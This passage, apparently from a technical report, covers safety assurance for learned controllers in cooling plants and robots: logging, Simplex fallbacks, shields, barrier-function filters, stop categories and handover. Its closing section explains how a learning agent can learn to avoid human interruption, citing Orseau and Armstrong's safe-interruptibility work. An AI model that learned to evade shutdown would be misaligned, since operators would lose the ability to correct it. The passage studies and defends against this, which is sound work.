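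The condition applies only to the quantity the safety rule needs, which can make it easier to meet. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, a monitor that had to determine the load in every cell could tolerate one false channel, while one that needed only the total load could tolerate three. If engineers know in advance that certain channels can be trusted, and those channels alone determine the quantity, every other channel may be wrong.

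Meeting the condition gives a guarantee only when the measurements contain no noise. With real sensors, the monitor may still reject the true state as inconsistent with the readings. A plant with only two thermometers can still be cautious by acting on the warmer reading. At a setpoint of 47°F, with sensors showing 47 and 45°F, the monitor would use the 47°F reading and raise an alarm. That protects the building whichever sensor is wrong, but gives up the energy saving when the main sensor was right.

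### What a log must hold

Some events will be discovered only through a complaint, and engineers will then need a log to reconstruct what happened. Mittag and colleagues' detectors use a basic record of each step: the observed state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the run ended. A plant needs a more detailed record, because conditions can change between a measurement and its effect. Saad Saoud's simulation is a good model for such a log because it separates the true condition, the sensor reading, the decision, the action and the physical response.

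The log should record both the raw reading and the value the controller used, because the two can differ, as when Luo and colleagues' program filled short gaps with older measurements. It should also record the model version, the limits in force and the predictions for the chosen setting. Exploratory steps should be marked, or the 14 or so deliberate experiments a day will look like mistakes. Because the BMS can alter a setting, the log should include both the value the controller sent and the value that reached the equipment. It should show alarms, manual changes, repairs and recalibrations on the same timeline, using synchronised clocks.

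For the chiller plants, storing 62 inputs, 250 predictions from the ten networks and 24 values for the settings sent and applied would take 336 numbers per decision, or less than a megabyte a day. Storing every candidate setting would take nearly three gigabytes a day. Engineers can instead save the model, the program and its random seed, and regenerate the candidates from them.

Engineers can test the log by replaying it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked that a restored simulation reproduced the original run before relying on their comparisons. Engineers cannot replay a building's weather, but they can feed the saved readings into the saved controller and check whether it produces the logged command. If it does not, the log is incomplete. Even a complete log holds only what the sensors reported, so a technician should regularly measure the water temperature with a separate thermometer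 and record the result.

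## Limiting what a learned controller can do

Engineers can use a log to explain a bad command only after the equipment has carried it out. To stop bad commands earlier, they put a simpler, trusted mechanism between the learned controller and the equipment. The learned controller proposes each command, and the mechanism lets it through, changes it or puts another controller in charge. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe it as separating capability from authority, so that the learned controller can be the most capable part of the plant without having final authority over it.

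The main advantage is that the proof has to cover only the trusted part, which can be simple enough to analyse completely. Nobody has to prove that ten neural networks will always choose well.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade control software. A factory might want better software without shutting down the process, but new software can contain mistakes. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes how to install it while the system runs, and demonstrates the method on a process used in making semiconductors. Lui Sha, a co-author, published a broader account in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's idea as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

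A Simplex system has an untrusted controller that performs well, a fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that monitors the plant and switches between them. The module puts the fallback in charge when the untrusted controller's actions could lead to danger. It returns control to the untrusted controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

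The fallback can perform much worse than the controller it replaces, as long as it keeps the plant safe. In a chiller plant, the old sequence of operations is an obvious candidate. Purdue University's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the uses of Simplex.

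### The last moment to switch

The switching rule must allow for the time the fallback takes to start cooling. Suppose a server hall must stay at or below 27°C and warms by 0.5°C a minute without cooling. The fallback takes six minutes to start cooling because pumps and chillers start in sequence. The hall warms by 3°C in that time, so the switch must happen by 24°C. If the cooling has stopped, switching at 25°C is too late, even though the hall is still within its limit, because it will reach 28°C before the fallback starts cooling.

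*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every limit, and *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within the limits from that state onward. In this example, 25°C is admissible but not recoverable.

The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If $r$ is the fastest warming rate, $t_f$ the time the fallback needs and $\Delta$ the time between checks, the switching temperature is

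$$T_{\text{switch}}=T_{\max}-r\,(t_f+\Delta)$$

With a check every minute, the system must switch to the fallback at 23.5°C, because a hall just below that temperature could reach 24°C by the next check. With a check every five minutes, the threshold falls to 21.5°C, which leaves the learned controller little room to save energy. If the fallback took effect in two minutes instead of six, the threshold with one-minute checks would rise to 25.5°C, giving the controller more room.

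Returning control needs its own threshold. If the learned controller took over again as soon as the hall fell below 23.5°C, it might warm the hall straight back up, and the plant would keep switching between controllers. Engineers can avoid this by waiting until the hall has cooled to, say, 22°C before handing control back.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names sudden transitions between controllers as a main difficulty with Simplex, and proposes using a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands. This could work well for a fan speed, but mixing a safe command with an unsafe one does not always give a safe result. If one controller would steer a robot left around a pillar and the other would steer it right, the average of their commands would drive it into the pillar.

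The 24°C threshold is set for the case where all cooling has stopped. A less pessimistic rule uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the plant could reach under the proposed command. If the command leaves half the cooling running and the hall warms by at most 0.25°C a minute, it gains at most 1.5°C in six minutes, so the switch could wait until 25.5°C. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) applies this kind of analysis to the switching rule. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes that reachability methods can greatly enlarge the region in which the untrusted controller may operate.

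The extra room depends on the remaining cooling staying on, so the calculation must account for a chiller trip if one is possible. The calculation must also finish in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes systems that check whole sequences of commands at runtime and revert to a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

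### Removing unsafe actions in advance

Simplex replaces the whole controller, which is drastic if only one of its possible actions is dangerous. In shielding, a program called a shield blocks individual actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to generate the shield from a rule written in temporal logic, the family of notations that includes STL. The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions before each decision, or it can check the action the controller has chosen and correct it only if it would break the rule.

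Suppose a plant has three chillers of 400 tons each, and a chiller that stops cannot restart for two hours. The building needs 700 tons now and could need 900 within the hour. Stopping one chiller leaves 800 tons, which is enough for now, so a check that covers only the next five minutes would allow it. An hour later the plant could be 100 tons short, with no permitted way to make it up. A shield that covers the full two hours removes "stop a chiller" from the controller's allowed actions as long as such a shortfall is possible.

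Luo and colleagues' filter, which also discarded options in advance, looked only 15 minutes ahead. A shield can look further ahead if engineers can describe the plant with a manageable number of states and actions. Shields are therefore better suited to decisions such as which machines to run than to finely adjusting twelve setpoints.

Shields can also protect the equipment during training, when a controller tries actions whose effects it has not yet learned. A shield that gives the controller a list of safe actions has an advantage here, because the controller learns from an action it selected. If the shield instead replaces the controller's choice, the training program has to record the replacement, or it will credit the result to the wrong action.

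### Changing a command as little as possible

A continuous setting, such as a water temperature, can be corrected by a small amount instead of being accepted or blocked. Engineers often calculate the correction with a *control barrier function*, written $h$, which is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. At each step the next value must satisfy

$$h_{\text{next}}\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

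where $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The condition limits how much of the remaining margin the system may use up in one step.

For supply water with a limit of 45°F, the margin is $h=45-T$. If the water is at 44°F, the margin is 1 degree. With $\gamma=0.2$, at least 0.8 of a degree must remain after the next step, so the next temperature may be at most 44.2°F. If the water reaches 44.2°F, the condition allows at most 44.36°F at the following step, then about 44.49°F. After $k$ steps the margin is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times the original, which is never negative, so the water never gets warmer than 45°F. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives this short proof.

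The choice of $\gamma$ determines how early the filter acts. Starting from 44°F, the highest permitted temperatures are:

| $\gamma$ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44.05°F | 44.10°F | 44.23°F | 44.40°F |
| 0.2 | 44.20°F | 44.36°F | 44.67°F | 44.89°F |
| 1 | 45°F | 45°F | 45°F | 45°F |

With $\gamma=1$, the filter only checks that the next step stays within the limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes how the filter intervenes earlier and with more damping as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

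The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Suppose that raising the chiller setpoint by $u$ degrees warms the water by $0.5u$ over the next step. The learned controller proposes a rise of 1°F, which would bring the water to 44.5°F. The filter solves

$$\min_u\ (u-1)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 45-(44+0.5u)\ \ge\ 0.8$$

The answer is $u=0.4$, so the setpoint rises by 0.4°F and the water warms to 44.2°F. If the controller had proposed a rise of 0.3°F, the filter would not have changed it.

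The method works only if some available command meets the condition. On a very hot afternoon the water might warm by half a degree even with every chiller at full power, and then no setpoint would bring the next temperature down to 44.2°F. Engineers therefore have to show that the equipment can always meet the condition, or provide a fallback for when it can't.

Making the smallest change to a command now can also require a large change later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that the usual filter ignores how the current command affects later interventions. Such a filter might let the water warm all morning, as much as the condition allows, and then have to make a large correction when the cooling load rises at noon.

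Small corrections also reduce the permitted operating range. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies safety filters to assisted race driving, compares small corrections with hard overrides. A control barrier function corrects more smoothly than a hard override, but it generally keeps the system in a smaller region than the largest one that could be made safe.

### Safety filters on robot arms

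Robots that take instructions in words now have filters of this kind, and several recent tests measured what the filters prevent and how they affect the robot's performance. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model receives a camera image and the instruction and identifies the object most likely to get in the way. A second model finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its position and shape. AEGIS then fits an ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper. The gap between them serves as $h$, and the filter adjusts the robot's commanded movement 20 times a second. Each adjustment takes about 0.36 milliseconds, so the filter hardly slows the robot down.

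Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.69% to 77.85%. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 50.88% to 68.13%, because a collision can knock an obstacle onto the object the arm is meant to pick up.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran the AEGIS filter on the same benchmark, using a different model to name the obstacle. Collisions fell almost as much as in the original test, but the gain in completed tasks was much smaller. Agarwal then added ellipsoids to cover the wrist and forearm, and extended the filter to follow moving obstacles.

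Filters have reduced task success more on physical arms. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle in the path of a robot arm in every trial. The arm hit the obstacle every time without a filter and never with one. But the filter also cut the π0.5 model's success rate at closing a drawer from 45% to 5%.

| Test | Episodes without a collision, before and after adding the filter | Tasks completed, before and after |
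|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, AEGIS in simulation | 18.69% → 77.85% | 50.88% → 68.13% |
| Agarwal, AEGIS in simulation | 16.56% → 69.25% | 60.00% → 64.88% |
| Agarwal, extended filter, moving obstacles in simulation | 34.38% → 72.73% | 62.93% → 61.38% |
| Agarwal, extended filter, physical arm | 5 of 16 → 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 closing a drawer, physical arm | 0% → 100% | 45% → 5% |
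| Huang and colleagues, GR00T closing a drawer, physical arm | 0% → 100% | 70% → 40% |

The two physical experiments were small, with 16 or 20 trials for each figure. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, every task completed without the filter also involved a collision, so the filter raised the rate of collision-free success even when the overall success rate dropped to 5%. The rates also depend on the task. When GR00T had to put a sponge in a basket, it succeeded slightly more often with the filter (40%) than without it (35%).

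The robot often failed after avoiding the obstacle because the filter had pushed its arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover. Hu and colleagues saw the same problem in simulation. The policy had learned what to do along the usual path to the drawer, but had no examples that started elsewhere, such as half a metre to the left.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this with more varied demonstrations. The policies still learned from 200 demonstrations per task, but 150 of these now took different routes, such as curved paths or paths offset to one side. With the filter on, π0.5 now closed the drawer in 75% of trials and GR00T in 70%. When the demonstrations went around actual obstacles, both succeeded in 90% of trials.

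The π0.5 policies still needed the filter after they were retrained on the varied demonstrations. Without it, they avoided collisions on the sponge task in 65% to 80% of trials with familiar obstacle arrangements, but in only 35% to 50% of trials with unfamiliar ones.

### Checking that a command still fits the plant

A command that is safe when an agent chooses it can be wrong a second later. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assembly line with a planner built on a language model. The planner takes about a second to decide to restart a stopped conveyor, and the command may then wait for an operator's approval. Meanwhile, someone pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed and within every numerical limit, but the situation it was based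 on has changed.

The XAIR system requires each command to include the assumptions behind it. A restart command, for example, includes the time of the decision, how long the decision remains valid, and conditions such as "the line is in run mode" and "the gripper is open". XAIR checks these conditions again just before releasing the command.

That check is much more reliable in the controller that holds the line's state than in XAIR, which reads a copy that lags slightly behind. D'Agati and colleagues paused an emulated line up to 200 milliseconds after submitting a restart command. In 567 of 1,100 trials, the command acted on a paused line despite XAIR's check. When the controller checked the line's state at the moment of execution, this happened in none of 1,100 trials, and valid commands still went through. The figure of 567 depends heavily on when the pauses came, so it is not an estimate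 of how often this happens in factories.

Another problem arises if someone pauses the line and resumes it before the command arrives. A simple check passes because the line is running again, although the jam may have changed what is on the conveyor. In 1,000 trials of this kind, the simple check let 285 commands through after an interruption. D'Agati and colleagues prevented this with a version number that goes up whenever the line's state changes. The command carries the number from the time of the check, and the controller rejects the command if the number has changed.

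A version number that covers too much blocks valid commands. When it covered everything the controller owned, including three rapidly changing measurements, 37% to 100% of valid commands were never executed, depending on how fast the measurements changed. When it covered only the line's state, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands.

An agent in a building could use the same method. Its command to restart an air handler could run only if no technician has taken the unit out of service since the agent read its status. Such checks matter more when a person must approve each command, because the status has longer to change before the command runs. D'Agati and colleagues analysed a machine shop's event log and found that between 5% and 43% of decisions would have been out of date after an hour, depending on how the shop scheduled its work.

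Unlike other commands, XAIR releases stop commands without checking their conditions, because an outdated assumption should never delay a stop. It also cancels any earlier commands for the same machine that it has not yet released. The experiments used software controllers, and D'Agati and colleagues state that XAIR does not provide physical safety, which still requires separate safety equipment.

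### What the guarantees depend on

These methods are mathematically sound, but each guarantee applies to a model of the plant. Suppose the server hall warms by 0.7°C a minute because the owner has added servers since the engineers measured the rate. A switch at 24°C then lets the hall reach 28.2°C, even though the decision module worked as designed. Robust versions of control barrier functions can allow for bounded errors, as *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but someone still has to know how large the error can be. If the predicted supply-water temperature can be wrong by 0.1°F, for example, the filter should hold the prediction to 44.1°F instead of 44.2°F.

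The measurements also have to be right. If the main sensor in the chiller plant reads 2°F low, the filter calculates $h$ from the false reading and lets the water reach 47°F. This problem is more complicated for robots because they infer an obstacle's position from images. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the program has identified the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. These conditions often did not hold in their simulation, which partly explains why 22% of episodes still had a collision. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. Agarwal found that in six of 624 episodes the naming model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object.

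When Agarwal's filter finds no permitted command, it carries out the policy's original command and records the event, so it gives no protection in what may be the most dangerous situations. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is safe only if the fallback controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. A crash of the operating system they share with the learned controller can therefore remove the protection. *S3A* describes a version that moves the fallback controller and decision module to a separate chip.

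Finally, a filter would do nothing about the hot wing, because no temperature limit had been set there. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to collision filters for robots, which largely assume that the instruction is acceptable. A robot told to pour water on a laptop can do so without hitting anything. Chen and colleagues trained policies only on safe tasks, such as putting a power bank on a tray, and tested them on matching dangerous ones, such as putting it on a cooktop. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The paper proposes an extra check before the robot acts, using either written rules about which objects must not go together or a second model that judges the scene. The written rules are easier to inspect, but someone has to think of each dangerous combination.

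### How tight the limits should be

Tight limits can make a controller so cautious that it fails to do its task. In Agarwal's simulations with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but did not finish its task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% when the filter covered the whole lower arm. The equivalent in a building would be a plant that always stays within its limits but saves hardly any energy.

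A reward for saving energy can also make a controller push constantly against a limit. If warmer water takes less energy to produce, the learned controller will propose warmer water at every step, and the filter will trim each proposal. With $\gamma=0.2$ and five-minute steps, water that starts at 44°F can reach 44.89°F in 50 minutes and then stay close to the 45°F limit all day. The filter keeps the water within the limit, but so close to it that a small error in the sensor or the model is enough to break it. Engineers can set the filter's limit lower, at 44.5°F for example, and accept a smaller saving.

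In a research agenda published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues argue that large general-purpose models should assist with perception and planning but should not control equipment directly. They propose Simplex as the last layer of protection, with shielding for individual bad actions and a switch to the fallback for more serious problems. They report no experiments of their own and list four unsolved problems. Engineers need to turn informal intentions into rules a computer can check, ensure that the computer's description of a scene matches the physical scene, combine evidence about separate parts into a case for the whole system, and keep that case valid as models and surroundings change. Facility managers in the chiller trials ran into the first problem when they tried to list their limits.

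The argument against tight limits is that they stop a learned controller from finding settings engineers would not have chosen, which is the reason for using one. An engineer who wanted supply water no warmer than 45°F might reasonably have capped each chiller's setpoint at 45°F. That cap would have prevented the 47°F setpoint and its saving, but it would also have protected the building if the main sensor had been the faulty one. Checking the sensors first would have made a looser cap much easier to justify.

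The robot experiments suggest that some of the lost performance can be recovered without loosening the limits. Huang and colleagues kept the filter but changed the training, and the success rate with π0.5 rose from 5% to as much as 90%. The equivalent for a building controller would be to train it with its limits in force, so that it learns to work well within them.

There is less evidence about how much limits increase energy use in buildings. For example, in Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated house, hard comfort constraints made the learned controllers use roughly 30% more energy. Trane relaxed some of the limits in the chiller trials, but the published savings do not show how much energy this saved. An owner could measure the effect by running the same controller under tight and loose limits on alternate days, once engineers had established that the loose limits were safe.

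## Stopping a learned controller and handing control back

Operators still need a way to stop a learned controller, even though limits make them less likely to need it. "Shutdown" can mean three different acts, and choosing the wrong one can do more damage than the controller was doing. An operator can cut the power to the equipment, bring the equipment to a safe state (one in which it can be left alone without causing harm), or remove the learned controller and keep the facility running under another one.

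The server hall in the earlier example warms by 0.5°C a minute without cooling. If an operator reacts to a strange setpoint by switching off the cooling when the hall is at 22°C, the hall reaches its 27°C limit ten minutes later. Switching off the servers as well would stop the heat, but it would cause the outage that the cooling is meant to prevent.

A chiller or a fan is usually safe when it is off, but turning it off may endanger the people who depend on it. In a hospital, fans keep the air pressure in an operating theatre higher than in the corridor, to keep dirty air out, and the pressure in an isolation room lower, to keep infectious air in. Both differences disappear soon after the fans stop.

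A standing humanoid robot needs its motors to stay upright. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives the Unitree H1's height as 180 cm and its weight as 47 kg. If its power were cut while it was standing, it could fall on whatever was beside it.

### Stops built into the hardware

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to a humanoid robot.

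| Stop category | Power to the motors | A standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Collapses |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | Could crouch first, then switch off |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Stands still, but can move again |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to the summary of emergency stop rules in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. One person must be able to trigger it by hand, according to Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable. The stop stays in force until someone resets it where it was triggered, and the reset permits a restart but must not cause one.

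A category 1 stop is quick for an arm bolted to the floor. In the ABB controller described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about a second. A humanoid may need longer to crouch, and a controller has to keep it balanced while it does. If that controller is the faulty learned policy, the stop depends on the program that someone is trying to stop. A category 1 stop for a humanoid therefore needs a separate, trusted controller for the last few seconds before the power goes off.

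Emergency stops rely on a person noticing. Safety instrumented systems act by themselves, and engineers rate them by how often they fail to act. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that is needed no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Out of 10,000 demands, it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
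| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.1 to 1 |

Functions needed more often have a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 2, for example, allows between one failure in a million hours and one in ten million hours. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and test the system, so meeting the failure limit is not enough by itself.

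Testing has a large effect on the figure, because a dead safety system looks the same as a healthy one until someone needs it. For a single device with a rate $\lambda$ of hidden dangerous failures and a time $T$ between tests, the average probability of failure is about

$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

since a hidden failure lasts, on average, half the time between tests. A device with one such failure per hundred years and a yearly test has a probability of 0.005, within the SIL 2 range. If the owner tests it only every five years, the probability rises to 0.025, which is SIL 1.

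Suppose the ordinary controls let a process overheat once in ten years, and a safety system with a failure probability of 0.005 monitors it. An accident should then happen about once in 2,000 years. But if half of the control failures come from a bad thermometer that the safety system also relies on, the safety system will miss that half, and accidents will happen about once in 20 years. Sharing the thermometer makes accidents roughly a hundred times more frequent, which is why engineers give a safety system its own sensors and logic.

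A learned controller can also weaken this protection without interfering with the safety system. If it saves energy by running the process close to the threshold, the process might overheat once a year instead of once every ten years. The safety system would be as reliable as before, but it would have to act ten times as often, so accidents would happen once every 200 years instead of once every 2,000.

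A watchdog timer detects a controller that has stopped working. It counts down, and the controller must restart the count before it reaches zero. For a controller that decides every five minutes, engineers might set the watchdog to 12 minutes, so that learned control ends after two missed messages but not after a single late one. This would catch the lost connections that interrupted the Swiss and Indiana trials, but not a controller that sends bad settings on time.

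Engineers also have to decide what the plant does when the watchdog timer reaches zero. Keeping the last settings is simple and fine for an hour, but if the connection fails at three in the morning, the building may still have its night settings when people arrive.

### Handing control back in software

Cooling plants most need the third act, removing the learned controller while the plant keeps running. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms in Google's 2018 data centre system, four of which concern taking the controller out of service.

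| When it acts | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Before a setting reaches the plant | The system discards actions it has low confidence in |
| | It checks actions against the operators' limits in the cloud, and the local control system checks them again on site |
| While the controller runs | Continuous monitoring for broken limits |
| | Constant communication between the cloud and the plant |
| When control changes hands | Automatic failover to a neutral state if the controller breaks a limit |
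| | Smooth transfer, to prevent sudden changes |
| | Rules and heuristics as a backup |
| | A human override that supersedes any action by the AI |

The announcement does not explain what the neutral state is or how the transfer works.

Google's operators had asked for the learned controller to run the cooling directly. They had learned useful practices from the earlier recommendation system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, and they wanted similar savings without the effort and supervision it required. This makes their override a weaker safeguard, because operators who wanted to supervise less will be watching less closely when they need to use it.

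An override also increases energy use. Gamble and Gao report that the system's energy savings over historical performance grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. At 30%, returning to the old level of performance raises the energy needed for the same cooling by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). Overheating a hall would be worse, but the extra energy use gives an operator with only a vague suspicion a reason to wait.

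Luo and colleagues report that in the Trane trials, once an operator had enabled the learned controller, either of two events would disable it automatically and return the plant to its hand-written sequence of operations. One was a measurement or setting that broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. The other was a failure to produce any setting, because of a software bug or conflicting limits. DeepMind's team and the building management provider could also disable the controller by hand whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. No limit covered the hot wing, so only disabling the controller by hand could have dealt with it.

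After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume. An emergency stop likewise needs a manual reset, whereas Simplex designs return control automatically once the plant is stable. Automatic return makes sense when the cause was a passing disturbance. But if the cause was a drifting sensor, the plant would look healthy under the old rules, the learned controller would resume, and the same problem would recur. Luo and colleagues sometimes discovered faulty data only because the plant had switched the learned controller off, so having a person investigate each stop was worth the delay.

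For agents that plan and use tools, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, along with measures short of a full stop, such as throttling and pausing. The Trane switch already met the first recommendation because it sat in the building management system, but a language-model agent that carries out its own "stop" command would not. The document also assigns responsibility for undoing an agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment. For a building agent, that could mean finding and reversing forty changed setpoints, which the operator can do only with a log of the old values.

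### Taking over without a jump

Suppose the learned controller has set the chilled water to 47°F and the old rules call for 42°F. If the rules take over at once, every running chiller suddenly has to work harder, and the plant may start another one that it will not need an hour later. A simple remedy is to move the setpoint in steps:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\text{clip}(s_{\text{rules}}-s_t,\,-\delta,\,\delta)$$

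where $s_t$ is the current setpoint, $s_{\text{rules}}$ is the one the rules call for, and $\delta$ is the largest step allowed. With steps of half a degree every five minutes, the transfer takes 50 minutes. That is too slow if the operator removed the controller because the building was getting hot, so the ramp should allow larger steps towards colder water than towards warmer water.

When a learned controller moves a valve directly, the conventional loop that takes over from it must also start from the valve's current position. That loop usually adds two terms, one proportional to the present error and one, the integral, that builds up while an error lasts. If the loop has been idle but still calculating, its integral may have grown for hours in response to errors the loop could not correct. Suppose the valve is 60% open, the water is 2°F too warm, and the loop opens the valve by 5% per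 degree. The proportional term is 10%, so the integral should start at 50% to leave the valve where it is. An integral that had climbed to 100% would open the valve fully. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the idle loop's integral so that the loop's output matches the valve's actual position.

A learned controller that only chooses setpoints mostly avoids this problem, because the fast loops never stop running. But the old rules still have to take over the plant in its current state. If the learned controller also decides how many chillers run, and it stopped one 20 minutes ago, a two-hour restriction on restarting means the old rules can't use that chiller for another 100 minutes. The rules are a safe fallback only if they can handle every state the learned controller might leave the plant in.

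Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each handover, which is a rough guide to how long an operator should wait before judging whether removing the controller solved anything.

### What owners have deployed since

Use of learned controllers has spread since 2018, but little published evidence shows how often operators take back control. Uptime Institute says Google, Microsoft and Meta already use AI-driven analytics and control in their cooling systems. Phaidra, a vendor, reports that over about two years of running chiller plants at the drug company Merck's West Point site, its own product's results kept improving as the equipment aged.

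*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes one of the newest systems built for live use. It controls the chilled-water valves of air handlers and fan-coil units, a job normally done by a conventional loop that is tuned once, when the building opens. The system learns from the building's own data, without a simulator, and retrains every night. It runs on a device inside the building, so it doesn't depend on a cloud connection. Fixed safety bounds limit the learned part. Because the controller moves valves directly, handing control back to a conventional loop must account for the loop's integral term as well as its setpoint.

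*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage. It cites a deployment in a tropical facility that saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

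### Whether a controller learns from being stopped

A controller that keeps learning may learn from its own interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner doesn't want this, because the outdoor boxes matter more and the shutdowns were only meant to keep the robot dry.

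Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to treat an interruption as a change in the robot's own action instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot's program temporarily follows another policy, such as "stop and go in". Whether this biases learning depends on the update rule. Two standard methods store a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and revise it after every step. Q-learning uses

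$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

and Sarsa uses

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action $a'$ possible in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the robot takes next, even if an interruption forces it.

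A simplified version of the warehouse shows the difference. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and suppose the robot has already learned that, once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. The table shows the value of going outside over four trips.

| Trip | Weather | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Rain, interrupted | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Dry | 0.79 | 0.56 |
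| 4 | Rain, interrupted | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Long run, as $\alpha$ shrinks | | 0.9 | 0.45 |

On the rainy trips, Q-learning still uses the value of carrying a box, because that was the best action available. Its value for going outside ends up above the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so its value for going outside ends up at 0.45 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing Sarsa's update slightly, so that it uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had pressed the button.

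They call a policy *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as well as one that will never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under several conditions:

- The number of states and actions is finite, and the robot can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded. For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares do not, so that learning never stops but the noise dies out.
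- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, while random exploration fades away.
- The probability that a press of the button takes effect rises to 1, but slowly enough to preserve that exploration.

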